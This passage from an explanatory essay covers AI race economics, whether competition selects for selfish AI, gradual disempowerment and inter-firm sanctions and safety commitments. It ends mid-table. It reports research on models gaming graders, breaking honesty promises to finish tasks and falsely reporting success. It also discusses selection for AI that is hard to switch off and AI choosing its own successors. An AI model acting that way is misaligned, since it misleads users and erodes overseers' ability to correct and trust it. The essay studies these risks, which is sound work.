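If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain eventually. This is because the first firm to stop would give up its growth long before its rival noticed and followed. If firms learn quickly enough, every equilibrium again ends in a halt (given a technical condition on profits), but each firm would prefer its rival to stop first, and they overshoot by roughly the length of the delay.

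Because of that wish, faster detection can either encourage or discourage stopping, particularly if each firm suspects that the other may be of a kind that never stops. It makes it easier for a firm to stop first and rely on the other to follow, but also less risky to keep going until the other's halt is confirmed. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and as the detection delay shortens, the equilibrium in which both stop early can disappear and later return. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

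### Three companies and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to measure how much faster competitors go than they would under a common rule. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower allows more safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability. In the model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a rule that set the same share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

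Companies accept a month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, by enough. Under a common rule, a month's delay costs the industry only the discount rate r, which is 0.0025, since the commercial prize goes to one of the companies anyway. A single company that delays also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which in the model costs it another 0.025. And it receives only a third of the benefit, because its caution protects its two rivals as well. Gan calls this last effect the hazard externality. It triples the reduction in hazard that a racing company requires:

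3 × (0.0025 + 0.025) = 0.0825

That is 33 times what the common rule requires. Removing either force from the model gives the results in the middle rows:

| What drives the companies | Cut in cumulative hazard that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest and hazard externality | 0.0825 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
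| Prize contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first, because their effects multiply. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

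These figures rest on assumptions and are not estimates of what real companies would do. Gan took two of the inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that share. The model therefore calculates how far a common rule would slow such a race, but it does not show that companies would race at that speed.

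The result depends heavily on these inputs. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap on average, which is less than the externality explains. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, even the strongest contest does not make companies choose the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The coordinated pace also seems hard to imagine as policy, since almost no computing power would go to research for more than five years. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would lower the risk only to 47 per cent.

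Safety work reduces risk less than one might hope if nothing limits speed. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racers would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, taking the extra from what they offer customers. The risk would still fall, but only to 54 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

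The oddest result is that open source would slow companies to the pace of the common rule without any rule. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. A company's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each company would weigh the two as the whole industry does. The result depends on complete and immediate publication. A delay would give the publisher a head start, secret research would bring the contest back, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement could use the findings to catch up. The model also treats catastrophe as a failure to control AI, so it leaves out people who would misuse what the companies published.

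### More competitors, and one that holds back

In most of these models, risk rises with the number of companies. In Gan's model, two companies devote 11 per cent of their computing power to research, and the risk is 53 per cent. Three companies devote 50 per cent, and the risk is 75 per cent. Four devote 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 per cent. Gan assumes here that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each additional company adds its own hazard, companies may each do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

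*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Beyond a critical number of competitors, firms race even though the expected value to them of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explains, as reported by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the doom model, a player whose opponent is certain to build also builds for this reason. The same reasoning may also explain why some executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation but keep building it.

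Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if there are few firms, though it could improve safety if there are many.

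Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes firms that delay releasing a system to learn from a rival's experience with its own. In the paper's model, a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are very similar.

Gan also tested the claim that a developer who holds back makes no one safer. If only one of three companies adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the improvement follows from the assumption that each company creates a third of the hazard, since the risk would fall to about 61 per cent even if the rivals did not respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so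 a firm that slows down while an equally advanced rival keeps racing does not reduce the hazard. Whether lone restraint helps thus depends partly on whether the danger adds up across companies or comes only from the leader.

Whether firms slow down also depends on how their rivals respond. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's business, and speed up if it is worth less. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, and that all the firms can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because, at the slower pace, each company in Gan's model would gain by speeding up again.

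## Whether competition selects for unsafe AI systems

The economists' models are about how fast companies will build AI, and they take the danger of each system as given. But competition may also affect what kind of systems companies build. Developers, customers and automated tests keep some systems and discard others, and new systems start from those that were kept. A careful company could therefore end up with dangerous AI if its tests rewarded the wrong behaviour, while customers who refused to buy anything but obedient AI could get it even from a reckless industry.

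Selection can act in at least three places:

| What competes | What differs | What decides which ones spread |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Speed and spending on safety | Profits, investors and regulators |
| AI products | Abilities, price and behaviour | The people and companies that choose between them |
| Behaviours of one model in training | How the model responds to a task | The score from a grader, usually a program that marks its answers |

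The theorem that defectors displace cooperators has so far been about developers. It does not establish which AI products customers will prefer or which behaviors a model will learn in training.

### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own designs at the expense of others, with or without a conscious motive. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat them both.

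The argument begins with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as sufficient for natural selection. Hendrycks expects AI to meet all of them:

- Variation: armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, so there will be many systems with different goals and abilities.
- Retention: new systems resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier versions, imitate rivals and reuse data and designs. Exact copying is unnecessary.
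- Differential fitness: people copy and use some systems more than others.

The next premise is that competition weakens the safety measures that could otherwise steer this process. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning because it worked better, although nobody fully understands how these systems learn from data. Hendrycks expects oversight to decline for the same reason. A company might check its AI's advertisements carefully at first, check less after a year without mistakes, and eventually give the system a budget and an open-ended goal. Rivals that kept checking would be slower and pay more.

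The last premise is that selection favours selfish traits once safety measures no longer restrain it. An AI agent that will break the law when it expects not to be caught has more options than one that never will. A system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature would mostly help AI systems cooperate with each other rather than protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and far more capable systems might gain little from humans. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other, since they have much more in common with each other than with humans. Group selection would favour all-AI groups once humans added nothing to a group's performance, and groups that cooperate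 internally can be vicious to outsiders. Hendrycks puts more hope in well-designed training objectives, artificial consciences that block harmful actions, and institutions.

These points are persuasive if humans are just another competitor in the population, trying to win the cooperation of stronger ones. But people currently also decide which AI systems to copy, so they don't need to win a system's goodwill if they can reliably discard systems that lack it.

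### Breeding and going feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), replying to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's three conditions. But they argue that the conditions establish only that selection takes place, not which traits it favours. Dogs also meet the conditions, and many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His premises require only the minimal kind, which includes dog breeding, but his conclusion requires the blind kind that operates in the wild.

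They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. A process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild on most of them:

| | Evolution in the wild | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| **New variants** | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers plan |
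| **Inheritance** | Mostly from parents | From earlier versions and from many rivals |
| **Selection** | Blind | By engineers, customers and regulators |
| **Reproduction** | Outside human control | People decide what to copy and release |

The argument depends mostly on the differences in selection and reproduction. Borrowing between lineages complicates family trees, but it doesn't necessarily stop selection. Bacteria often exchange genes with unrelated bacteria, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

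Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI is domesticated, but that does not make it safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army that selected the deadliest AI weapons would be breeding AI in the same sense. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could well make them selfish and very dangerous.

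Boudry restated the case in May 2026 in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, after the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI that can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control, and argue that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. Boudry welcomes the distinction, which resembles the one between domestication and blind evolution, but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest. He does not think it would be easy to reverse, because the copies that best evade attempts to destroy them would be the ones that multiply, and humans have eradicated only one of their own infectious diseases, smallpox.

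The domestication argument shows that selection among AI systems need not produce selfish ones. Whether it gives any reason for confidence that selection won't do so depends on how well the people selecting the systems can tell which traits they are selecting for.

### What buyers can see

Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete partly on their safety records and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

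Air passengers can hardly overlook a crash, they know which airline was responsible, and they are the ones at risk. A customer who asks an AI system for a long report or a complex program may never discover what is wrong with it. Suppose an honest system completes 80 tasks out of 100 and admits it failed at the rest, while a rival completes only 75 but reports success on all 100. A buyer who counts apparent successes will rate the honest system higher only after catching more than 80 per cent of the rival's false reports. If the buyer also deducts three other successes for each false report caught, catching more than 20 per cent is enough.

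Buyers can select for honest AI systems without detecting every lie, provided they punish the lies they find. Liability laws and public incident reports could have the same effect. But if buyers rarely check, or treat a system's false report as an ordinary failure, the market rewards systems for looking helpful. Buyers also have little reason to punish a system for risks that fall mainly on other people.

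Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways AI may be harder to domesticate than earlier technologies were to regulate. One is its wide range of uses, which makes it hard to list every possible failure in advance. They reply that this variety also exposes AI to many kinds of testing and regulation, and they see no reason why these would combine to favour selfishness. That may be too optimistic, because testers and users may share a weakness. Most of them reward a system that appears to have done what they asked, even if it has not.

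The other difficulty is that engineers do not understand how their systems work inside. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders succeeded for centuries without knowing anything about genes. But a breeder can see whether a dog bites. Hidden traits caused more trouble. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that breeding potatoes sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and made the plants poisonous. A trait that appears only when nobody is checking would be even harder to breed out.

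They also consider an AI system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They argue that this objection is nearly circular, since a system would already need to be selfish to have a motive for this deception. For natural selection to explain the deception, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In 2024 they knew of no compelling reason to expect this.

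### Selection during training

Recent experiments make it possible to watch selection at work inside a single training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the process follows a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of any trait changes under selection. If copying leaves the trait itself unchanged, the equation is

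change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the answer's fitness, and w̄ is the average fitness. In a simple copying process, an answer's fitness is its reward, so the covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers sound confident, and that the grader accepts 60 per cent of the confident answers and 50 per cent of the others. The covariance between confident tone and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016, and the average reward is 0.52. If training copies answers in proportion to their reward, the share of confident answers rises in one round by 0.016 / 0.52, or 3.1 percentage points, to 23.1 per cent. This can happen even if the grader does not consider tone. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", and their estimates closely tracked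 the changes they measured in real language models.

A more worrying trait is a tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the developers intended. When the grader is right, a model with this tendency behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, so both get the same score. The model with the tendency scores higher when the grader is wrong. If the grader makes mistakes on 5 per cent of tasks, and the models are otherwise equal, the tendency can grow from 1 per cent of a population to half of it in about 90 rounds of copying. A better grader slows the spread but does not reverse it. With mistakes on 1 per cent of tasks, the same growth takes about 460 rounds.

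In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this tendency. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

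| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on coding tasks, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate experiment, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

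A trait that the developers did not intend grew over a single run because the selection process rewarded it, and the model did not have to be selfish beforehand. This is evidence against Boudry and Friederich's claim that nothing suggests a gradual build-up. But siding with a grader is different from wanting to survive or spread. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek a grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, and their measure does not distinguish the two.

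The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect.

Varied training may partly explain why reward-seeking spreads. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is very rare at the start. If 1,000 rounds of training cover 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can earn a reward in about ten rounds, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn one in all 1,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for breaking down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.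 The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods.

Developers can also select for good traits. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, researchers at OpenAI rewarded truthfulness, acceptance of correction and similar qualities in realistic scenarios, and the improvement carried over to several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. So the direction of selection depends on the breeder, as the domestication argument holds. But training selects for whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the breeder intended.

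None of these experiments included customers or rival companies. A monopolist that used the same grader would get the same result, so the experiments do not show that competition causes the problem. Competition might worsen the problem by leaving companies less time to check graders, or reduce it if customers avoided products with the resulting faults.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats training and markets as the same kind of process. A training loop carries successful instances of a model into the next round, a customer gives the next job to the instance that finished the last one, and a platform cuts off an instance that breaks its rules. But some training environments use an automated scorer that checks only whether the agent finished its task. Suppose an agent ought to stop before finishing in one situation out of ten, and human judges reward it for stopping. An agent that always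 finishes then earns a reward 90 per cent of the time from people and 100 per cent of the time from the scorer. An agent that stops when it should earns a reward 100 per cent of the time from people and 90 per cent of the time from the scorer. The careful agent therefore spreads only if people do more than half of the judging. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so a company in a hurry has a reason to use less of it.

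### When AI systems choose their successors

Domestication requires people to control which systems survive. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 on its own, and they stressed that people must keep this control. Some companies now want to give up part of that control, including Zhipu, which plans a self-training model.

Boudry and Friederich argue that even self-improving AI would probably not bring back blind natural selection, because such systems could plan their own development and choose which features to keep. They suggest that natural selection should matter less as intelligence increases.

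They may be right about that, but it gives people little protection. Dogs are friendly to humans because humans chose the friendly ones, and a breeder with other aims would produce a different animal. If AI systems selected their successors by their own standards, the process could be entirely deliberate and still produce systems that disregard human interests. Boudry and Friederich's paper is about natural selection and does not rule out other routes to disaster.

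Much depends on whether people can still check the results. Suppose that each new generation has a 1 per cent chance of losing some restraint that humans built in, and that nobody ever restores it. After 69 generations, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the restraint is gone. If people use tests to catch nine out of ten losses and repair them, it takes about 690 generations to reach the same probability. If generations of AI become very short, as Hendrycks expects, even 690 might not take long. The calculation also assumes that the tests stay equally effective, but a model that has learned to do what graders reward might pass them without keeping the restraint.

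A company that let its AI select successors without waiting for human approval could move faster than one that required approval. If a small lead were valuable, the race among developers would weaken human control over which AI systems are selected. This is the most plausible link between competition among developers and competition among AI systems, but it depends on what developers stand to gain or lose and on the rules that bind them.

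### Losing influence without a hostile system

People could also lose control to AI systems that are neither selfish nor deceptive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives might be enough to cause this. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do more and more of what people do at lower cost, each organisation gains by replacing them, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. This could happen without any single breakthrough in AI or any system seeking power.

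The choice facing each organisation can resemble a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose each of 100 companies saves 5 units by handing its decisions to AI, but each handover makes the owners of every company lose influence over society worth 0.1 units. A company that delegates saves 5 and its owners lose only 0.1 from its own decision, so it delegates whatever the others do. When all 100 have delegated, each company has saved 5 but its owners have lost 10. In practice, much of the loss would fall on people who own no company, so companies would have even less reason to take it into account.

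Most of the objections to Hendrycks do not defeat this version of the argument, because people as a whole could lose influence even if customers selected only honest and obedient products and every product did exactly what its owner asked. However, it needs other assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such gradual scenarios, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. If mass unemployment or a political backlash interrupted that progress, the loss of power might stop well before it was complete.

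Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say a permanent loss of control would require three steps: institutions would have to hand important authority to AI, people would have to lose meaningful influence as a result, and every realistic way of regaining that influence would have to disappear. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. For example, a government that lets AI assess tax returns can still overrule the AI, replace it or change the law.

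A company can take decisions back from AI only if it still employs people who know how to make them. Paying these people in years when they are not needed puts the company at a disadvantage against competitors that do not. Each firm may therefore stop employing them, even if none wants to give up control for good. Laws that required every competitor to keep trained staff would remove this disadvantage, as legal requirements do for other safety costs.

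A small-scale test shows how obedient AI systems can produce bad results together. *Worse Together* (2026) simulated groups of people sharing a limited resource, such as access to an online service or a queue for adding code to a common project. In some runs, one AI agent served everyone. In others, each person had their own agent, with or without a way for the agents to communicate. The simulation used requests that current models could handle individually, so that differences between the arrangements would reflect coordination rather than ability. Groups did worse when each person had their own agent than when everyone shared one.

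The agents had not evolved to be selfish, and nobody selected among them during the test. Each worked for a different user, and they had no common goal. The experiment covered four artificial settings and did not measure human influence, so it supports only the part of the disempowerment argument that says individually adequate systems can fail as a group. The remedy it suggests is a single agent that serves everyone. Such an agent can settle conflicts over a shared resource, but across a whole economy it would give one system, and whoever controlled it, power over what everybody else received.

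## Sanctions, promises and agreements between rivals

A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of breaking it only if the penalty is large enough. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2, a player gains 1 point by defecting, whatever the other does. If an outside authority fined every defector 1.5 points, defecting would leave a player 0.5 points worse off than cooperating.

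| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

Cooperating is now the best reply whichever move the other player makes. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect if the authority caught every defector. If it catches only a fraction d of them, the expected fine dF must exceed 1, where F is the fine itself. An authority that catches one defector in five therefore has to charge more than 5 points, which is more than anyone can earn in the game.

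A decisive prize makes deterrence much harder. If a side that races alone also wins a prize of 100 points, the same authority needs a fine of more than 505 points. A winner that dominates everyone else can also refuse to pay, so sanctions in such a race have to take effect before anyone wins.

### Who pays for punishment

Rivals with no authority above them have to punish each other, and the punisher loses something by doing it. Suppose one of five developers defects, and each of the other four loses 1 point as a result. Any of the four could stop the defection by giving up 2 points, for example by ending a profitable partnership. This would save the four of them 4 points in total, but the one that acts would give up 2 points to save 1, so each would rather leave the punishing to another developer. A player who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free-rider.

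This second problem can be easier to solve than the first. Punishers give something up only when somebody defects, so they lose very little by maintaining a threat that everyone believes. Establishing such a threat is harder, because the first punishers face the most defectors.

Experiments show that many people punish others even when they cannot profit from it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. Every unit that a student contributed to a common project paid 0.4 units to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 units. If one student kept everything while the other three contributed everything, that student ended with 44 units and the others with 24 each.

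In some rounds, students could also pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another group member after seeing what everyone had contributed. No two students met more than once, so punishers could not benefit if their targets behaved better later. Even so, 84 per cent of students punished at least once, mostly targeting people who had given less than average. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 units, whereas about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment largely to anger at free-riders.

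People sometimes also punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), this time keeping each group together for ten rounds. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Some of this looked like revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Punishing cooperators was more common where people disapproved less of cheating on taxes and fares and where the rule of law was weaker.

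Punishment uses up resources, so higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that groups that could punish members earned more than groups that couldn't over 50 rounds, but not over ten. In a short race, rivals would suffer the losses from early conflicts and might never reach the peaceful period that follows. AI developers also disagree about what counts as reckless, so a penalized company may see the penalty as an attack by a competitor and retaliate.

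### Ostrom's conditions

Communities can organise punishment so that it does not depend on anger. Elinor Ostrom, whose principles Wilson and colleagues adapted for groups in general, derived them in *Governing the Commons* (1990) from long-lived systems for sharing pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. The systems that lasted generally had these features:

- clear boundaries, so that everyone knows who may use the resource;
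- rules that suit local conditions and match what users take to what they put in;
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people who must follow them;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users;
- graduated sanctions, which start low and rise with repeated or serious offences;
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes;
- outside governments that accept the users' right to organise; and
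- for larger systems, several layers of organisation, with small groups inside bigger ones.

One of Ostrom's cases shows how a community can pay for enforcement. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed residents to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half of every fine, which gave them an incentive to catch offenders, so the village did not have to rely on volunteers.

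Ostrom's evidence gives only limited support to hopes for similar agreements on AI. A villager who grazes too many cows does limited damage in plain view, and the village can adjust its rules next year. A low first penalty makes sense there because the community can survive a first offence.

### Sanctions and rewards in the race model

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds punishment to Han and colleagues' race model, in which unsafe developers advance s steps a round and safe ones advance one. A punishing developer always works safely and slows any rival it has seen working unsafely, but punishing also slows the punisher. In practice, punishment might mean reporting the rival's misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it.

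Suppose that punishment slows both sides by k steps a round, where k is smaller than s. In a short race the unsafe developer still wins, but more slowly, so it earns less prize money per round. In the earlier units, where two safe developers get 1 each, T falls from 2(1 − p)s to 2(1 − p)(s − k), where p is the risk of a setback. R, S and P stay at 1, 0 and (1 − p)s. Leaving aside the first round, in which there is nothing yet to punish, safety is risk-dominant when

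p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2k)

If s is 1.5, the threshold is 78 per cent without punishment, 71 per cent when k is 0.5 and 60 per cent when k is 1. When k reaches 1.5, an unsafe developer and its punisher both stop making progress, so neither wins the prize. The threshold then falls to 33 per cent. Developers do better if all are safe whenever the risk is above that same level, so the dilemma disappears. Strong enough sanctions can therefore work in a race even if they hurt the punisher as much as the target.

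Sanctions that slow the target much more than the punisher cause a different problem. Suppose that punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 steps a round and the target by 1. The safe developer now advances 0.7 steps a round and the unsafe one 0.5, so the safe one wins. At a 10 per cent risk of a setback, two unsafe developers would earn 1.35 each and two safe ones 1 each. But a punisher that meets an unsafe developer earns 1.4, and its rival gets no prize. Punishers therefore spread, and developers end up earning less than they would without sanctions.

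The paper describes this as over-regulation that holds back useful innovation. But like the earlier version, the model leaves out harm to outsiders, and counting that harm could turn most of the supposed loss into a gain.

Second-order free-riders, which work safely but never punish, appear in this model too. Once punishers have displaced the unsafe developers, the free-riders do as well as the punishers and can become more common by chance. Unsafe developers can then return, which brings back the punishers.

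Rewards work differently. A rewarding developer speeds up a safe rival by g steps, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge, and slows itself by k. Its threshold against unsafe developers is

p > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s)

With g at 3 and k at 1.5, that is 44 per cent. A reward helps only if the recipient gains more than the giver gives up, whereas punishment can help even if the target loses less than the punisher gives up. Rewarders remain rare because safe developers who accept help and give none always do better, but rewarders can start the shift from unsafe to safe work. In the model, rewards do not suppress risk-taking where it benefits developers. The paper therefore favours rewards when nobody knows the risk and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

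That advice assumes speed is harmless if the work is safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability becomes dangerous when it gets too far ahead of safety research, and a reward that made careful companies faster could increase the danger.

### Promises that bind only those who make them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to accept the possibility of punishment. Before the race, two developers can agree to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer who signs and then works unsafely faces sanctions, but one who refuses to sign can take risks without being punished. Developers who are willing to sign protect themselves by also working unsafely if their rival refuses.

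These are the approximate earnings per round at a 60 per cent risk of a setback, with s at 1.5, k at 1 and no cost for signing:

| Strategy | Against a signer who keeps the agreement and punishes cheats | Against a developer who refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, work safely and punish cheats | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sign and cheat | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Refuse to sign | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An honest signer does at least as well as the others against both opponents. Without agreements, an unsafe developer would earn 1.2 against a safe one, which would get nothing. With agreements, developers work safely only if their partner has promised to do the same, so an unsafe developer has no one to exploit.

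Two honest signers earn 1 each, and developers who refuse earn (1 − p)s, where p is the risk. Signing therefore earns more when p > 1 − 1/s, which is also when developers as a group do better if all are safe. If s is 1.5 and the risk is 20 per cent, refusing brings 1.2 and signing brings 1, so developers refuse, and in this model they are right to. Because developers sign only when safety is better for them as a group, a regulator doesn't need to estimate the risk beforehand.

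Enforcement is still essential. A cheat who signs with a safe developer that never punishes earns 1.2, so second-order free-riders, who leave the punishing to others, again give cheats a chance to succeed. In the simulations, some cheats survived when punishment was less efficient. Han and colleagues found similar benefits when an outside institution did the punishing, so that no competitor had to volunteer for it. Somebody must still fund the institution, and the model leaves out that cost.

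The arrangement depends on two features that an AI race may lack. First, in the model, a developer that refuses to sign endangers only itself. If its system could harm everyone, signers would gain little from its freedom to take risks, and racing against it would add to the danger. Second, each agreement has only two parties. If five developers all had to sign, and each was 90 per cent likely to, the agreement would take effect only 59 per cent of the time.

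### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have also made promises, some of which depend on what competitors do. In 2023, Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind and promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

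OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promises that if a model reaches a "Critical" capability, such as fully automating AI research, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But when OpenAI released the framework in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In a later post about new legal requirements, OpenAI said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

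Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might loosen its commitments if others did not keep similar ones. It revised the policy twice in 2025 and much more extensively on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

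Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to staying in line with the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are too.

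These promises resemble strategies from the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

| Policy | Starting point | What changes it | Closest strategy |
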